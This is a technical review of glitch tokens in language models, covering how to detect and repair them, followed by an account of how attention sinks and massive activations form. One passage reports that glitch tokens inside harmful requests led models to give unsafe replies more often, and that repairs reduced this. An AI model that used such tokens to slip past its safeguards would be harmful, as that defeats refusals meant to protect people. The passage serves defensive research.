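OpenAI's gpt-oss has public weights and shares its vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens with GPT-5. In September 2025, Finke measured the length of every row in its embedding matrix. About 936 rows formed a separate group with lengths of around 2, while the longest rows for English tokens, such as " accordingly" and " code", had lengths near 245. The short group consists almost entirely of the entries that weight decay should have shrunk, namely reserved entries and single bytes, including the 11 byte values from 245 to 255 that valid text never uses.

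Another entry in the group, number 20,373, consists of the last five of the six bytes that encode 澳门, the Chinese name for Macau. Finke suspected a mixture of two text encodings, but a fragment left over from BPE is a simpler explanation, and such a fragment could easily go unused.

Finke also suggested that the short group could reveal how long OpenAI had trained the model. Its spread would indicate the size of the starting values, and its average length would then give the number of training steps if the learning rate and decay were known. But decay shrinks the spread and the average by the same factor, so they can't distinguish small starting values from a long training run.

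The longest rows are harder to explain. Among tokens not written in the English alphabet, they included Abkhaz words and Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites, many with lengths of 200 or more. If these tokens had been unused, decay should have reduced their rows to the same length as the reserved entries. Yet GPT-5 misreads many of them, including the Abkhaz word for "population" that it could not repeat.

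To find out which of these tokens the models had learned, Finke took the Chinese tokens with the longest rows and asked five OpenAI models, four times each, to translate every token and name its language. Of the 49 tokens in his results, GPT-5 got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. The larger gpt-oss model, whose weights he could inspect, got only 10 right every time and 26 wrong every time. Claude 4, which he used as a control, always answered correctly, so the phrases were not too obscure to translate.

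Because a model receives only a token's number, repeated correct answers are good evidence that the token occurred in training. Finke concludes from such answers that OpenAI trained these models on phrases from adult websites. Wrong answers are much weaker evidence that it didn't occur, since a token can occur a few times without the model learning what it means.

Finke then compared the number of correct answers with the number of search results for each phrase on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Their rank correlation was 0.448, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Some GitHub repositories contain spam or lists of phrases to block, so the site is a plausible source. But a phrase that is common on GitHub is probably common elsewhere on the web too, as Finke points out, so the correlation doesn't show whether GitHub was the source.

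It is still unclear why poorly understood tokens have such long vectors. They may have appeared often in training. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found groups of objectionable words along strong directions in the output matrix of Qwen2.5-1.5B and attributed them to over-representation in the training text. But if gpt-oss's spam tokens had been that common in its training text, the model should have translated more of them.

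The Adam optimizer enlarges the updates of rare tokens, so a few near-identical spam pages could push a token's vector a long way in one direction without the model learning what the phrase means. This alternative explanation would account for both the vector's length and the model's confusion, and it would fit Finke's observation that these vectors resemble one another more than average. It is still a conjecture because none of these experiments varied the number of spam pages.

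A reader of Finke's post objected that length mixes the effects of many causes, which only experiments on the model could separate, and that the argument about unused tokens assumes separate matrices and a particular form of decay. The second objection is less serious for the shortest rows, because we can identify that group by its reserved entries and impossible bytes without any theory of decay. The first is a problem for the long rows. In the output embeddings that Lopardo and colleagues examined early in training, length rose with a token's frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell, so a long vector is not a reliable sign of either frequent use or good training.

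### Replies that the vectors do not predict

An unused token's vectors explain why a model fails to repeat it, but not which answer the model gives instead. A random input vector might resemble another word's, which could produce a stable error such as "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp". OpenAI has not released the weights of the models that gave the best-known replies, so outsiders can't check this.

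The changing replies at temperature 0 need a separate explanation, because the same weights and input should always give the same scores. Rumbelow and Watkins's guess about rounding errors requires the leading scores to be almost equal and the hardware to add numbers in a different order from run to run, which slightly changes the result. An uninformative input vector makes near-ties more plausible but doesn't guarantee them. On an open model, researchers could measure the gap between the two highest scores and check whether replies vary only when that gap is as small as the rounding error.

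## Finding and repairing glitch tokens

Missing training leaves traces in a token's embeddings, so researchers can look for under-trained tokens in a model's weights before they prompt the model at all. Land and Bartolo do this in four steps:

1. They exclude tokens that they can't easily put into a prompt. Some contain only part of a character's bytes. Others are unreachable, which means that the tokenizer outputs something else when it processes the token's own text.
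2. They rank the remaining tokens by how untrained their embeddings look.
3. They prompt the model with the most suspicious 2%.
4. They confirm a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% in every prompt.

For models with separate input and output matrices, they rank tokens by the length of the input embedding, shortest first, because unused tokens usually have short vectors. For models with tied embeddings, they use the shared direction in which unused tokens drift. They choose a set R of entries that are almost certainly unused, such as numbered placeholders, and average their embeddings. They then measure how far each token's direction is from that average:

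r = (1/|R|) Σ uᵢ, summed over the entries i in R

dᵢ = 1 − (uᵢ · r) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖r‖)

This is the cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 2 for vectors that point in opposite directions. If the average r is (−3, 0), a token with embedding (−2, 0.2) has a distance of about 0.005 and goes near the top of the list. A token with embedding (1, 2) has a distance of about 1.45 and goes near the bottom.

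In Google's Gemma models, all the embeddings resemble one another, which could make this measure less precise, so Land and Bartolo tried two corrections. Subtracting the mean embedding raised the number of confirmed tokens in Gemma 2B from 3,161 to 3,310, while removing the strongest shared direction lowered it to 2,889. Neither correction helped consistently across models, so they kept the simple formula.

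Land and Bartolo use three repetitive prompts. One describes a device that repeats its input and gives many identical examples. Another gives an example in which the answer starts with the phrase being asked about, then asks what the tested token means. The last repeats the token several times. The model writes three tokens after each prompt, and Land and Bartolo record the highest probability it assigns to the tested token at any of these nine positions. A model can therefore still pass if it first writes a space or a quotation mark.

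To check the 2% cut-off, they ran the prompts on 49,575 tokens of OLMo v1.7, without any shortlist. This confirmed 191 tokens. The top 2%, which is 993 tokens, contained 175 confirmed cases, so the shortlist finds about 92% of them with a fiftieth of the prompting. (Rankings based on the output embeddings confirm 177 to 179, so counts for this model vary slightly.)

The procedure can still misjudge tokens. A marker that appears only in inputs, such as Jamba's, fails the prompts even if it is well trained. A model strongly biased toward English may translate a foreign word instead of repeating it. Land and Bartolo also acknowledge that their threshold is strict, so a token can pass and still cause errors.

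### Other ways to search a vocabulary

Li et al. judge tokens only by the model's replies. The model has to repeat the token, spell it with hyphens between the letters and give its length. If it fails any of these tasks, the token counts as a glitch token.

Testing a whole vocabulary this way takes hours, so their tool, GlitchHunter, relies on glitch tokens lying close together in the embedding space. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, divides the network into clusters and tests a 5% sample from each cluster. It keeps the clusters where it finds glitch tokens, rebuilds the network from them and repeats until the set of remaining tokens stops shrinking.

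On eight open models, an average of 99.44% of the tokens GlitchHunter reported were glitch tokens by the three-task test, but it found only 63.20% of all such tokens. A run took 41 to 124 minutes, compared with 237 to 644 minutes for testing every token. GlitchHunter is useful for a quick survey, but a developer who wants to block every glitch token would still need to test them all.

*GlitchMiner* (Wu, 2026) looks for tokens that make the model's prediction uncertain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens, which is 0 when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The gradient of the entropy shows which changes to the input embedding would raise it, so the search can move towards promising tokens nearby instead of trying them all. Wu reports higher accuracy with fewer queries than earlier methods on ten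 models from five families.

*AnomaLLMy* (Waligóra, 2024) also searches for uncertainty but needs no access to the weights. Waligóra prompted GPT-4 to repeat each of the roughly 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary and recorded the five most likely first tokens of the reply, along with their probabilities, from OpenAI's API. The top choice had an average probability of 97.85%. He flagged a token if the entropy was above 1, if more than 10% of the probability fell outside the top five, or if the first choice led the second by less than 50 percentage points.

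He then repeated the test ten times for each flagged token, with random sampling. For 413 tokens most of the replies were wrong, and for another 65 some were. The other 1,143 flagged tokens were false alarms, often because GPT-4 split its probability between versions of a word with different spacing or capital letters. The whole search took about 20 hours and cost $24.39.

One of the worst tokens was "atrigesimal". Waligóra asked GPT-4 what a short C program with a function of this name would print. GPT-4 correctly answered 42, but it referred to the function by five wrong names, including "webElementX" and "richTextPanel".

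A search for uncertainty can miss a token that the model misreads with confidence. For example, if a model always repeats " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", the entropy of its output may be very low.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem because they train a classifier on the model's internal values. Their tool, GlitchProber, needs only a small sample of labelled tokens to screen the rest of the vocabulary. It had an average F1 score of 0.86 on five models. (The F1 score combines the share of reported tokens that are correct with the share of glitch tokens found, and its maximum is 1.)

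The methods differ greatly in the access they need:

| Method | What it searches by | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | length or direction of embeddings | tokenizer, embeddings and output probabilities |
| GlitchHunter | clusters of embeddings | embeddings and text replies |
| GlitchMiner | gradient of the entropy | full weights |
| GlitchProber | attention and feed-forward values | internal values while the model runs |
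| AnomaLLMy | uncertain predictions | vocabulary and an API that returns probabilities |

### How common glitch tokens are

Land and Bartolo typically confirm between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary as under-trained. Tang and colleagues report higher rates in ten models, from 11.86% in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.50% in Mistral-7B. These results are compatible because the two studies measure different things.

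*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) introduces GlitchQuiz, a version of the repetition, spelling and length tasks with more varied prompts. As in the test by Li et al., a token that fails any one task is classed as a glitch token.

The fragment "rastructure", which fails in Qwen3.8-27B, shows how broad the test is. To pass, the model has to copy the fragment, list its letters in order and count all 11. A model may have seen a fragment often enough to continue it correctly without knowing its letters. Tang and colleagues don't report which task "rastructure" failed, so the glitch-token label doesn't show that the model misreads it.

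Results for two Llama 3.1 models suggest that many spelling and counting failures reflect the model's general ability. The models share a vocabulary, but the 8-billion-parameter model has 10,293 tokens that it can repeat but not spell or count the characters of, while the 70-billion-parameter model has 5,829. The number of tokens they can't repeat differs much less, at 11,733 and 10,049. Tang and colleagues object that the failures must depend on the token, because the models correctly count the characters of at least 80% of their tokens. The failures do depend on the token, but some tokens are also harder to spell and count than others.

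The extra tasks explain only part of the gap. On the repetition task alone, the ten models' rates still range from about 6.8% to 9.6%, many times higher than Land and Bartolo's. Their 2% shortlist limits how many tokens they can find, but it isn't the main reason either, since the test without a shortlist confirmed only 0.4% of the OLMo tokens.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the different criteria for passing a token. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 30% and a wrong one 60%. Tang and colleagues always take the most probable token and require an exact copy, so the correct token fails. Land and Bartolo use a threshold of 1%, so it passes. Tang and colleagues also include tokens that contain only part of a character, which Land and Bartolo leave out.

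The wording of the prompt can affect how many glitch tokens are found as much as the number of tasks does. For Llama-2-7b-chat, Li et al.'s results imply about 2,300 glitch tokens on all three tasks, far fewer than the 6,425 that Zhang et al. counted with repetition alone. Li et al.'s prompts included worked examples and the beginning of the answer, which probably made the tasks easier.

The glitch tokens that Li et al. identified made up more than 2% of all tokens in three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. Tokens that common are unlikely to be almost absent from a model's training text, so the broad tests mostly find tokens that the model has seen but handles badly.

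Waligóra's result for GPT-4 supports the lower estimate. His 478 confirmed tokens are about 0.5% of the vocabulary, though he used a different method and a model whose weights are secret. For under-trained tokens, 0.1% to 1% is the better estimate. The higher figures matter to developers who need a model to copy or spell unusual strings exactly.

### Repairs inside the model

Researchers have tried three kinds of repair that change the model's weights or internal values.

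GlitchProber corrects feed-forward values while the model runs, which requires no retraining but adds computation to every request. It repaired about half of the glitch tokens in Zhang and colleagues' own tests, and increased response time by about 9% in tests by Tang and colleagues.

GlitchEdit, which comes from the same USENIX paper as GlitchQuiz, changes the token's embedding. It mixes the faulty vector with those of normal tokens nearby:

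e′ = (1 − α) e + α n

Here e is the old embedding, n is an average of the neighbours and α is a number between 0 and 1. In their comparison, Tang and colleagues vary α in steps of 0.1, try between one and ten neighbours, and keep an edit only if the model's replies improve. The edit adds no computation at run time, but in a model with tied embeddings it also changes how likely the model is to produce the token.

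*GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) adds small trained branches to the model without changing its original weights. The branches use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which represents a change to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin ones. A full change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, but two thin matrices of rank 4 need only 32,768. A gate activates the branches depending on the input, so that ordinary text passes through unchanged. Fan and colleagues report an average repair rate of 86.88% with less than 0.1% additional parameters.

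Tang and colleagues tested the three methods on the same ten models and found repair rates of 24.63% for GlitchProber, 58.39% for GlitchEdit and 70.73% for GlitchCleaner. The published figures for GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner are much higher, but they come from other models and tests, so the lower results don't refute them. Tang and colleagues were also comparing these methods with a new one of their own.

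### Replacing the token

Their new method, GlitchPatch, changes only the model's input. Waligóra had already found a simple version of this fix for GPT-4. The string "atrigesimal" is a single faulty token, but adding a space in front makes the tokenizer split it into three tokens that GPT-4 processes correctly. Any user can do this, although it slightly changes the text.

An obvious way to automate the idea is to delete the BPE merge that creates the faulty token, so that the tokenizer stops one step earlier. Tang and colleagues tried this with every glitch token in two models:

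| Model | Glitch tokens repaired | Normal tokens broken | Glitch rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.82% | 9.73% | 17.17% → 18.91% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 40.73% | 6.48% | 11.86% → 12.74% |

The overall rate went up because the tokenizer needs some faulty tokens to build good ones. Without the merge for "rastructure", Qwen's tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model then fails on a word it used to handle. Each deletion can affect several longer tokens, and normal tokens far outnumber faulty ones. In Qwen3.8-27B, the deletions repaired about 12,000 tokens and broke about 14,000.

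Undoing more levels of merges did not consistently repair more glitch tokens. In Llama, the share of repaired tokens fell to 33.14% at two levels and rose to 37.84% at three. In Qwen, it rose to 44.23% at two levels and fell to 38.61% at three. Each added level also broke more normal tokens in both models.

GlitchPatch therefore lets the tokenizer run as usual, then replaces only the known glitch tokens. "Infrastructure" keeps its own token, while a separate "rastructure" becomes a sequence of other tokens that spell the same text. This prevents the damage to normal tokens, but it doesn't determine which sequence to use. When Tang and colleagues chose the sequence by undoing each glitch token's last merge, they repaired only 38% to 44% of glitch tokens in three models.

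To find better replacements, GlitchPatch treats the byte boundaries of a glitch token as points on a line. It links two points whenever a normal token matches the bytes between them, and every route from the first point to the last is a possible replacement. For example, if "ra", "structure", "rast" and "ructure" are all normal tokens, then "rastructure" can be replaced by "ra" + "structure" or "rast" + "ructure". A replacement doesn't have to follow the order in which BPE built the token. Restricting the search to pieces from the token's own merge history lowers the repair rate for Qwen3.8-27B from 87.50% to 73.82%.

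A token can have dozens of routes, so the program first ranks them by how often their individual tokens and adjacent pairs fail a few short tests. It tries the best eight in full prompts. A candidate must pass one repetition, one spelling and one length test, and then receives a score from 12 further prompts:

U = F/12 − 2B/P − 0.02A/8

F is the number of prompts the replacement fixes, and B is the number it breaks. P is the number the model passed with the original token, and A is the number of tokens the replacement adds. Suppose the model passed 8 of the 12 prompts with the original token, and a two-token replacement fixes 3 of the other 4. The replacement scores 0.2475 if it breaks no prompts and −0.0025 if it breaks one. The program requires a score above 0.05, so it would accept the replacement only if it breaks none.

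The chosen replacement must then pass four more prompts before it enters a lookup table. After that, the system only checks each incoming token against the table, which increases average response time by less than 0.1%.

GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens in the ten models, ranging from 80.50% to 91.04%. The best of the other methods, GlitchCleaner, reached 70.73%. No normal token got worse, because the table never replaces normal tokens. In three models, replacing glitch tokens changed accuracy on questions about the neighbouring words by at most 0.2 percentage points, which is a more informative check for side effects.

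The result does not depend on letter counting, since GlitchPatch still repaired 82.24% of the tokens that the models couldn't repeat. However, the search uses repetition, spelling and length prompts to select replacements, and the final test uses the same three tasks with different wording. Results on other tasks are therefore a better guide to practical benefits.

Tang and colleagues tested 2,000 glitch tokens in each of five models on three such tasks:

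| Task | Original model | GlitchCleaner | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about a named thing | 43.7% | 58.4% | 69.3% |
| Copy a whole sentence | 39.5% | 53.8% | 65.7% |
| Use a name correctly in code | 52.6% | 61.3% | 68.3% |
| Average | 45.2% | 57.9% | 67.8% |

These gains are large, but every prompt contained a glitch token in a position where it mattered. On four general benchmarks, only 1.5% of the questions contained a token that GlitchPatch would replace. In those 489 questions, the replacement corrected five wrong answers and made two correct answers wrong. Most users would probably notice no difference, but someone working with unusual product names or code identifiers might.

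Glitch tokens can also affect safety. When harmful requests contained a glitch token, three models gave unsafe replies to an average of 23.4% of them. GlitchPatch reduced this to 6.1% and GlitchEdit to 8.8%. Tang and colleagues give no rate for similar requests without glitch tokens, so it is unclear whether 6.1% is the models' normal rate.

Replacement can't repair every token. In Qwen3.8-27B, 1,473 glitch tokens, or 5% of the total, have no alternative route within the limits of the search. Most are single bytes or other short units that the tokenizer can't divide further. The repair rate rose with the number of routes, from 85.4% for tokens with one to three routes to 98.7% for those with more than 50.

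A lookup table also works for only one version of a model. The developer has to rebuild it after any further training, and rebuilding took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. Because the table contains token numbers, only someone who can give the model those numbers directly can use it. People who use a commercial model through a website still have to change the text.

### Preventing the problem

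Developers have more options before they train a model, because they can still change the vocabulary without disturbing what the model has learned. Waligóra suggests that OpenAI could remove some of the faulty tokens from GPT-4's tokenizer. The merge-deletion experiment shows why removing tokens from a finished model is risky, at least when the tokenizer needs them to build other tokens.

Land and Bartolo recommend processing text the same way when building the tokenizer, training the model and using it. Line endings need particular care, as do special markers that appear as ordinary text. They also advise building the tokenizer from text that is representative of the model's training data.

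Another easy check is to turn every vocabulary entry into text, run the tokenizer on it and see whether the same entry comes back. Land and Bartolo found more than 1,400 emoji tokens in Cohere's Command R models that fail this test, all of them clearly untrained. The Gemma team released a fix after the same check revealed a problem with its HTML tags.

A developer can also train a small model first and look for under-trained tokens in its embeddings, while changes are still easy to make. A second run on different text can reveal errors in how the developer prepared the main training data.

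Fixing some causes would require changing BPE itself. Land and Bartolo propose limiting how much a single document can contribute to a pair's count, so that one repetitive file can't create its own tokens. The existing technique BPE-dropout randomly skips merges during training, so the model sees fragments that the tokenizer would normally merge into longer tokens. Land and Bartolo knew of no direct comparison showing how well this works on leading models.

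## How attention sinks form

Xiao and colleagues showed in 2023 that many attention heads put much of their attention weight on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. Researchers have since counted how many heads do this and traced how models produce the pattern.

A key can take most of the attention with a score only moderately higher than the others. Suppose a head compares a query with 1,000 keys, and one key's scaled score is 9.1 above the others, which are all equal. Since exp(9.1) is about 8,955, that key's weight is 8,955 / (8,955 + 999), or about 90%. Each of the other keys gets about 0.01%. With 10,000 keys, the same lead gives the key only 47% of the attention, and it would need a lead of about 11.4 to get 90%.

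### Measuring a sink

The most common measure comes from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For each head, they average the weight on the first token over all positions in a text of T tokens:

α = (1/T) Σᵢ aᵢ₁

A head counts as having a sink if its α is above 0.3, and the model's score is the share of its heads that do. With 64 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would have an α of about 0.07. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold. The score tends to fall as texts get longer, so comparisons need texts of equal length.

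| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

These are shares of heads, not of attention, so a head with an α of 0.31 counts as much as one with 0.99. Sinks on random tokens are good evidence that meaning has little to do with the effect. The subject of the text also hardly matters. Gu and colleagues found sinks even in a model with 14 million parameters.

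### From an early layer to a sink

The first token usually also has massive activations, a few values in its residual stream that are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) defines them as values with a magnitude above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) quotes this widely used definition but uses the largest value at the sink position instead of a fixed cut-off, because small models show the same pattern at lower values.

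Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these values lead to a sink in Llama and Qwen models. It starts in an early feed-forward block. In Llama, this block computes two linear projections of the normalised vector h, passes one of them through a smooth gate function, multiplies the two entry by entry and maps the result back to the residual stream. For tokens that develop massive activations, the gate function changes its input very little. The block then multiplies two linear functions of h, so its output depends on h quadratically. In a few channels (single dimensions of the residual stream), one direction s dominates:

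output in channel k ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

Normalisation gives h a length of about √d, where d is the number of dimensions. If s has length 1, the output is therefore about λₖ d cos²θ, where θ is the angle between h and s. A token with a cosine of 0.5 gets 100 times the output of a token with a cosine of 0.05. The affected channels have nearly the same trigger direction s, so they spike together and in almost fixed proportions.

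In Llama-2-7B, this amplification happens in the second of 32 layers. The massive activations then persist because each block adds its output to the residual stream, and later blocks usually add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller in those channels. A feed-forward block in layer 31 then cancels the massive activations by adding values of the opposite sign.

In between, each block normalises the vector before using it. Suppose d is 4,096 and a token has massive activations of 2,000 and 1,000, while its other entries have magnitudes around 1. The vector's length is then about 2,237, so dividing by the root mean square multiplies every entry by √4,096 / 2,237, or about 0.0286. The two large entries become 57.2 and 28.6, and the others shrink to about 0.03. A token with activations of 1,600 and 800 also ends up with 57.2 and 28.6. The next block therefore receives almost the same vector for both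 tokens, even though their ordinary entries may have been quite different.

The key matrix therefore produces nearly the same key for every such token. Sun and colleagues found that these keys typically vary in only one or two dimensions. In heads with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the fixed key gets a higher score almost regardless of the text. In other heads, the queries match ordinary keys better and no sink forms.

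Gu and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B, the first token's residual vector is much longer than average but its keys are much shorter. The keys still get high attention scores because they point in nearly the same direction as the queries. The first token's values are also short, so a head can give the token a large weight while adding little to the output.

Sun and colleagues tested how much sinks depend on key separation by training 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. Reducing each head from 128 dimensions to 8 lowered the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to 4.1%. Smaller heads have less room to keep the sink's key apart from the others, but the change also made the model worse at predicting text, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of key separation.

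### Why the first position becomes the sink

The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention block applies a fixed matrix to that token's normalised vector. At later positions, the output also depends on earlier tokens.

Sun and colleagues find that this fixed matrix turns almost any token towards the trigger direction. They tested seven models by placing each vocabulary entry first in the input, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of entries developed massive activations. The same tokens rarely did so at later positions.

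Most of the exceptions are rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their embeddings are still close to their starting values, probably because training seldom updated them. This connects sinks to under-trained tokens, since a token with a poorly trained embedding may not develop the usual massive activations even in the first position. Sun and colleagues did not test whether the exceptions also behave as glitch tokens.

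Full stops and line breaks can become sinks later in a text. In several early heads, these tokens attend strongly to themselves, much like the first token, which has no earlier tokens to attend to. Sun and colleagues trace this to the tokens' embeddings, which line up with the learned scaling in the normalisation step and so produce unusually large vectors. The same fixed matrices then turn these vectors towards the trigger direction.

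The zeros in the table above result from repeating a single token throughout the text, which gives every position the same value vector v in the first layer. Attention weights sum to one, so each position's output is Σⱼ aⱼv = v, however the head distributes its attention. The vectors stay identical in every later layer because RoPE does not rotate the values. All the tokens in Llama and Mistral therefore develop massive activations, and no single position attracts most of the attention. GPT2-XL adds a different position vector at each position, so the vectors of its repeated tokens differ and many of its sinks remain.

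Gu and colleagues also trained models in which the tokens of a short prefix could attend to one another in both directions. In these models, sinks appeared among the prefix tokens and not only on the first one.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of isolation most directly in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, they changed the attention mask so that one token well inside the text could attend only to itself, and left the attention of later tokens unchanged. That token became a new sink in both models, so isolation is enough to create a sink in these models at a position that would not normally have one.

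### Variance and super neurons

Li and colleagues attribute the effect of isolation to averaging. Averages vary less than the values that go into them. If a head gave equal weight to 16 independent values, the average would have a quarter of the standard deviation of a single value. The first token has no other values to average with its own, so its attention output varies more from one text to another. In the second layer of Llama-2-7B, the measured variation fell sharply after the first position.

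This measurement used random tokens because a fixed BOS token has the same vector in every text and therefore zero variance. But sinks also form on BOS tokens, which is evidence against variance as the literal trigger. A model processing one text also can't detect variance across texts. More likely, averaging pulls later tokens towards a common mean, while the first token keeps a direction that the feed-forward block can pick out.

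Their other intervention fits this reading. They took the attention output o of an ordinary token and stretched its difference from the mean μ:

o′ = μ + λ(o − μ)

Stretching the difference changes the direction of the output o, and with a large enough λ, the token became a dominant sink. Multiplying all of o by the same factor changes only its length and did not have this effect.

Li and colleagues also found a few "super neurons" with unusually large weights in the second layer's feed-forward block. Neuron 7890 responds strongly to the first token and hardly at all to later ones. Most of its output weights are close to zero, but a few are large, so it writes mainly to a handful of channels, including channel 2533. After the next normalisation, the first token's value in that channel is about 263 times its average magnitude across channels.

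Super neurons are probably the amplifier that Sun and colleagues describe. Sun and colleagues report that the neurons feeding the massive channels each have two sets of input weights that are nearly parallel. Such a neuron multiplies two nearly proportional dot products, which gives the squared term in their formula. Both groups also locate the jump in the same block of Llama-2-7B.

### GPT-2 uses a different circuit

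GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each embedding and a learned bias b to each query. Llama-2 has neither. A score in GPT-2 therefore contains two parts that involve the key at position j (before scaling):

(q + b) · kⱼ = q · kⱼ + b · kⱼ

The second part does not depend on the current token, so it raises or lowers the score of position j equally for every query. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that this part is much larger for the first position than for any other. The first layer's feed-forward block turns the first position vector into a signal with massive activations in a few channels. The key matrices and the query bias respond most strongly to those channels.

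One study measured attention to the first position in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, using 300 samples of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. It averaged the attention weight on that position from tokens in the second half of each sample, because early tokens have few other positions to attend to. In layers 4 to 11, the average was 0.563 in the unchanged model.

| Change to GPT-2 | Share of the original weight that remains |
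|---|---|
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 3.0% |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 6.2% |
| Swap the raw position vectors at the same point instead | 99.0% |
| Remove all position vectors | 17.5% |
| Set the query bias to zero | 44.7% |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 50.3% |
| Zero the key weights for the three main massive channels | 65.2% |
| Zero the key weights for three random channels | 100.0% |
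| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 99.7% |

In the first row, the first token can still attend only to itself, but the sink nearly disappears when the token gets the second position's vector. Isolation alone is therefore not enough to produce the sink in GPT-2, although it is in Llama. The query bias is important but doesn't fully explain the sink, since almost half the weight remains without it.

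Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that each part of this circuit is missing from at least one other model that still has sinks. They conclude that different architectures produce sinks in different ways. If so, a fix that disables one model's circuit may fail in another.

### Changes before the sink appears

The circuits above explain how a sink forms on a typical input, but the layer where it first appears can differ between prompts. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) used this variation to look for early signs of a sink. They count a sink as formed at the first layer where at least half the heads give the first position an average weight above 0.3, counting only queries from later in the text.

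To make sure they weren't just detecting depth, they compared prompts at the same layer of the same model, before any of them had a sink. For each prompt, they computed the singular values of the matrix of token vectors, which show how much the tokens vary along each main direction. They then trained a classifier to predict whether a sink would appear in the next layer. With information about current attention alone, its average precision was 0.857, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Adding information about the singular values raised it to 0.913. In the strictest comparison, the signal was clearest two to three layers before the sink.

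Yang and Song also changed the singular values after a layer had computed its attention, and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same size. In Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1, moving the values towards the pattern found shortly before a sink made later sinks slightly weaker. In OpenAI's gpt-oss, a change learned in the same way made later sinks stronger on all 30 test prompts. These experiments show that the spread of the token vectors can affect a later sink. But the pattern can't simply be the cause of sinks, because moving the values towards it weakened them in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1.

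The massive activation usually appears before the sink, but Yang and Song's results for Qwen3 did not always follow that order. The massive activation appeared at layer 6 for all 50 prompts, while the sink formed at layer 7 for 40 of them and at layer 3 for the other 10. The massive activation could have led to the sinks at layer 7, but something else must have started those at layer 3. Yang and Song note that a sink can disappear after it first forms, so the early sinks may not all be the same phenomenon as the lasting ones.

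### When sinks appear in training

Sinks form fairly early in training. Gu and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with about 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings, for 20,000 steps of about a million tokens each. The sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then grew stronger. A lower learning rate delayed and weakened it. When the model had too little training data, it overfitted and the sink disappeared. After instruction tuning, chat models have about as many heads with sinks as their base models.

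Weight decay had a stronger effect. Raising the decay rate from 0 to 0.5 increased the share of heads with a sink from 15.2% to 41.1%. At a rate of 2.0, the share fell to 6.1%, but the model also predicted text much less well.

As training of Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models went from 100 billion to 200 billion tokens, the share of heads with a sink rose from 46.0% to 63.3%, while the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848. Sinks can therefore become more common across heads while the massive activations shrink.

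### How massive activations grow

McClendon and colleagues followed this rise and fall in small models they trained, mainly one with 51 million parameters, and in saved checkpoints from open Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

The architecture makes it likely that some channels will carry massive activations, but chance determines which ones. The top three channels were entirely different across three training runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds. Within one run, the eventual top three were already in the lead after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps.

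The large values then grow until weight decay balances the optimizer's push. McClendon and colleagues write the condition for growth as

G̃ > λ

Here λ is the decay rate and G̃ is the rate at which the optimizer's updates would enlarge the weights that write to the channel. G̃ falls as the activation grows, and the activation peaks when G̃ equals λ. In their experiments, the peak was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, so quadrupling the decay rate would halve it. Sun and colleagues found a change in the same direction in their much larger model, where turning off weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275.

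To test the cause of the decline, McClendon and colleagues continued training from a checkpoint near the peak. Without weight decay, the median activation at the sink position kept rising. With weight decay, it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% with the usual falling learning rate. These results are good causal evidence about the median activation, but weaker evidence about the largest activation, because that levelled off instead of falling when the learning rate was constant.

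The Adam optimizer also affects how sinks form, as it affects the output embeddings of unused tokens. In Pythia, the raw gradient's push on the large channels was about 0.0001, far below the decay rate of 0.01. Adam's rescaling raised the push above the decay rate for the large channels but not for random ones.

As training continues, the massive activations become concentrated in fewer channels. In Pythia-410m, the top three channels accounted for 55% of the sink token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99% at the end of training. The top channels can compensate for one another. At step 16,000, removing any one of the three lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, but removing all three lowered it by 0.08.

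### Do massive activations cause sinks?

Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, tested this by holding three massive channels at zero or at their typical value throughout the model:

| Model | Attention to the first token before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.049 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 | 0.713 |
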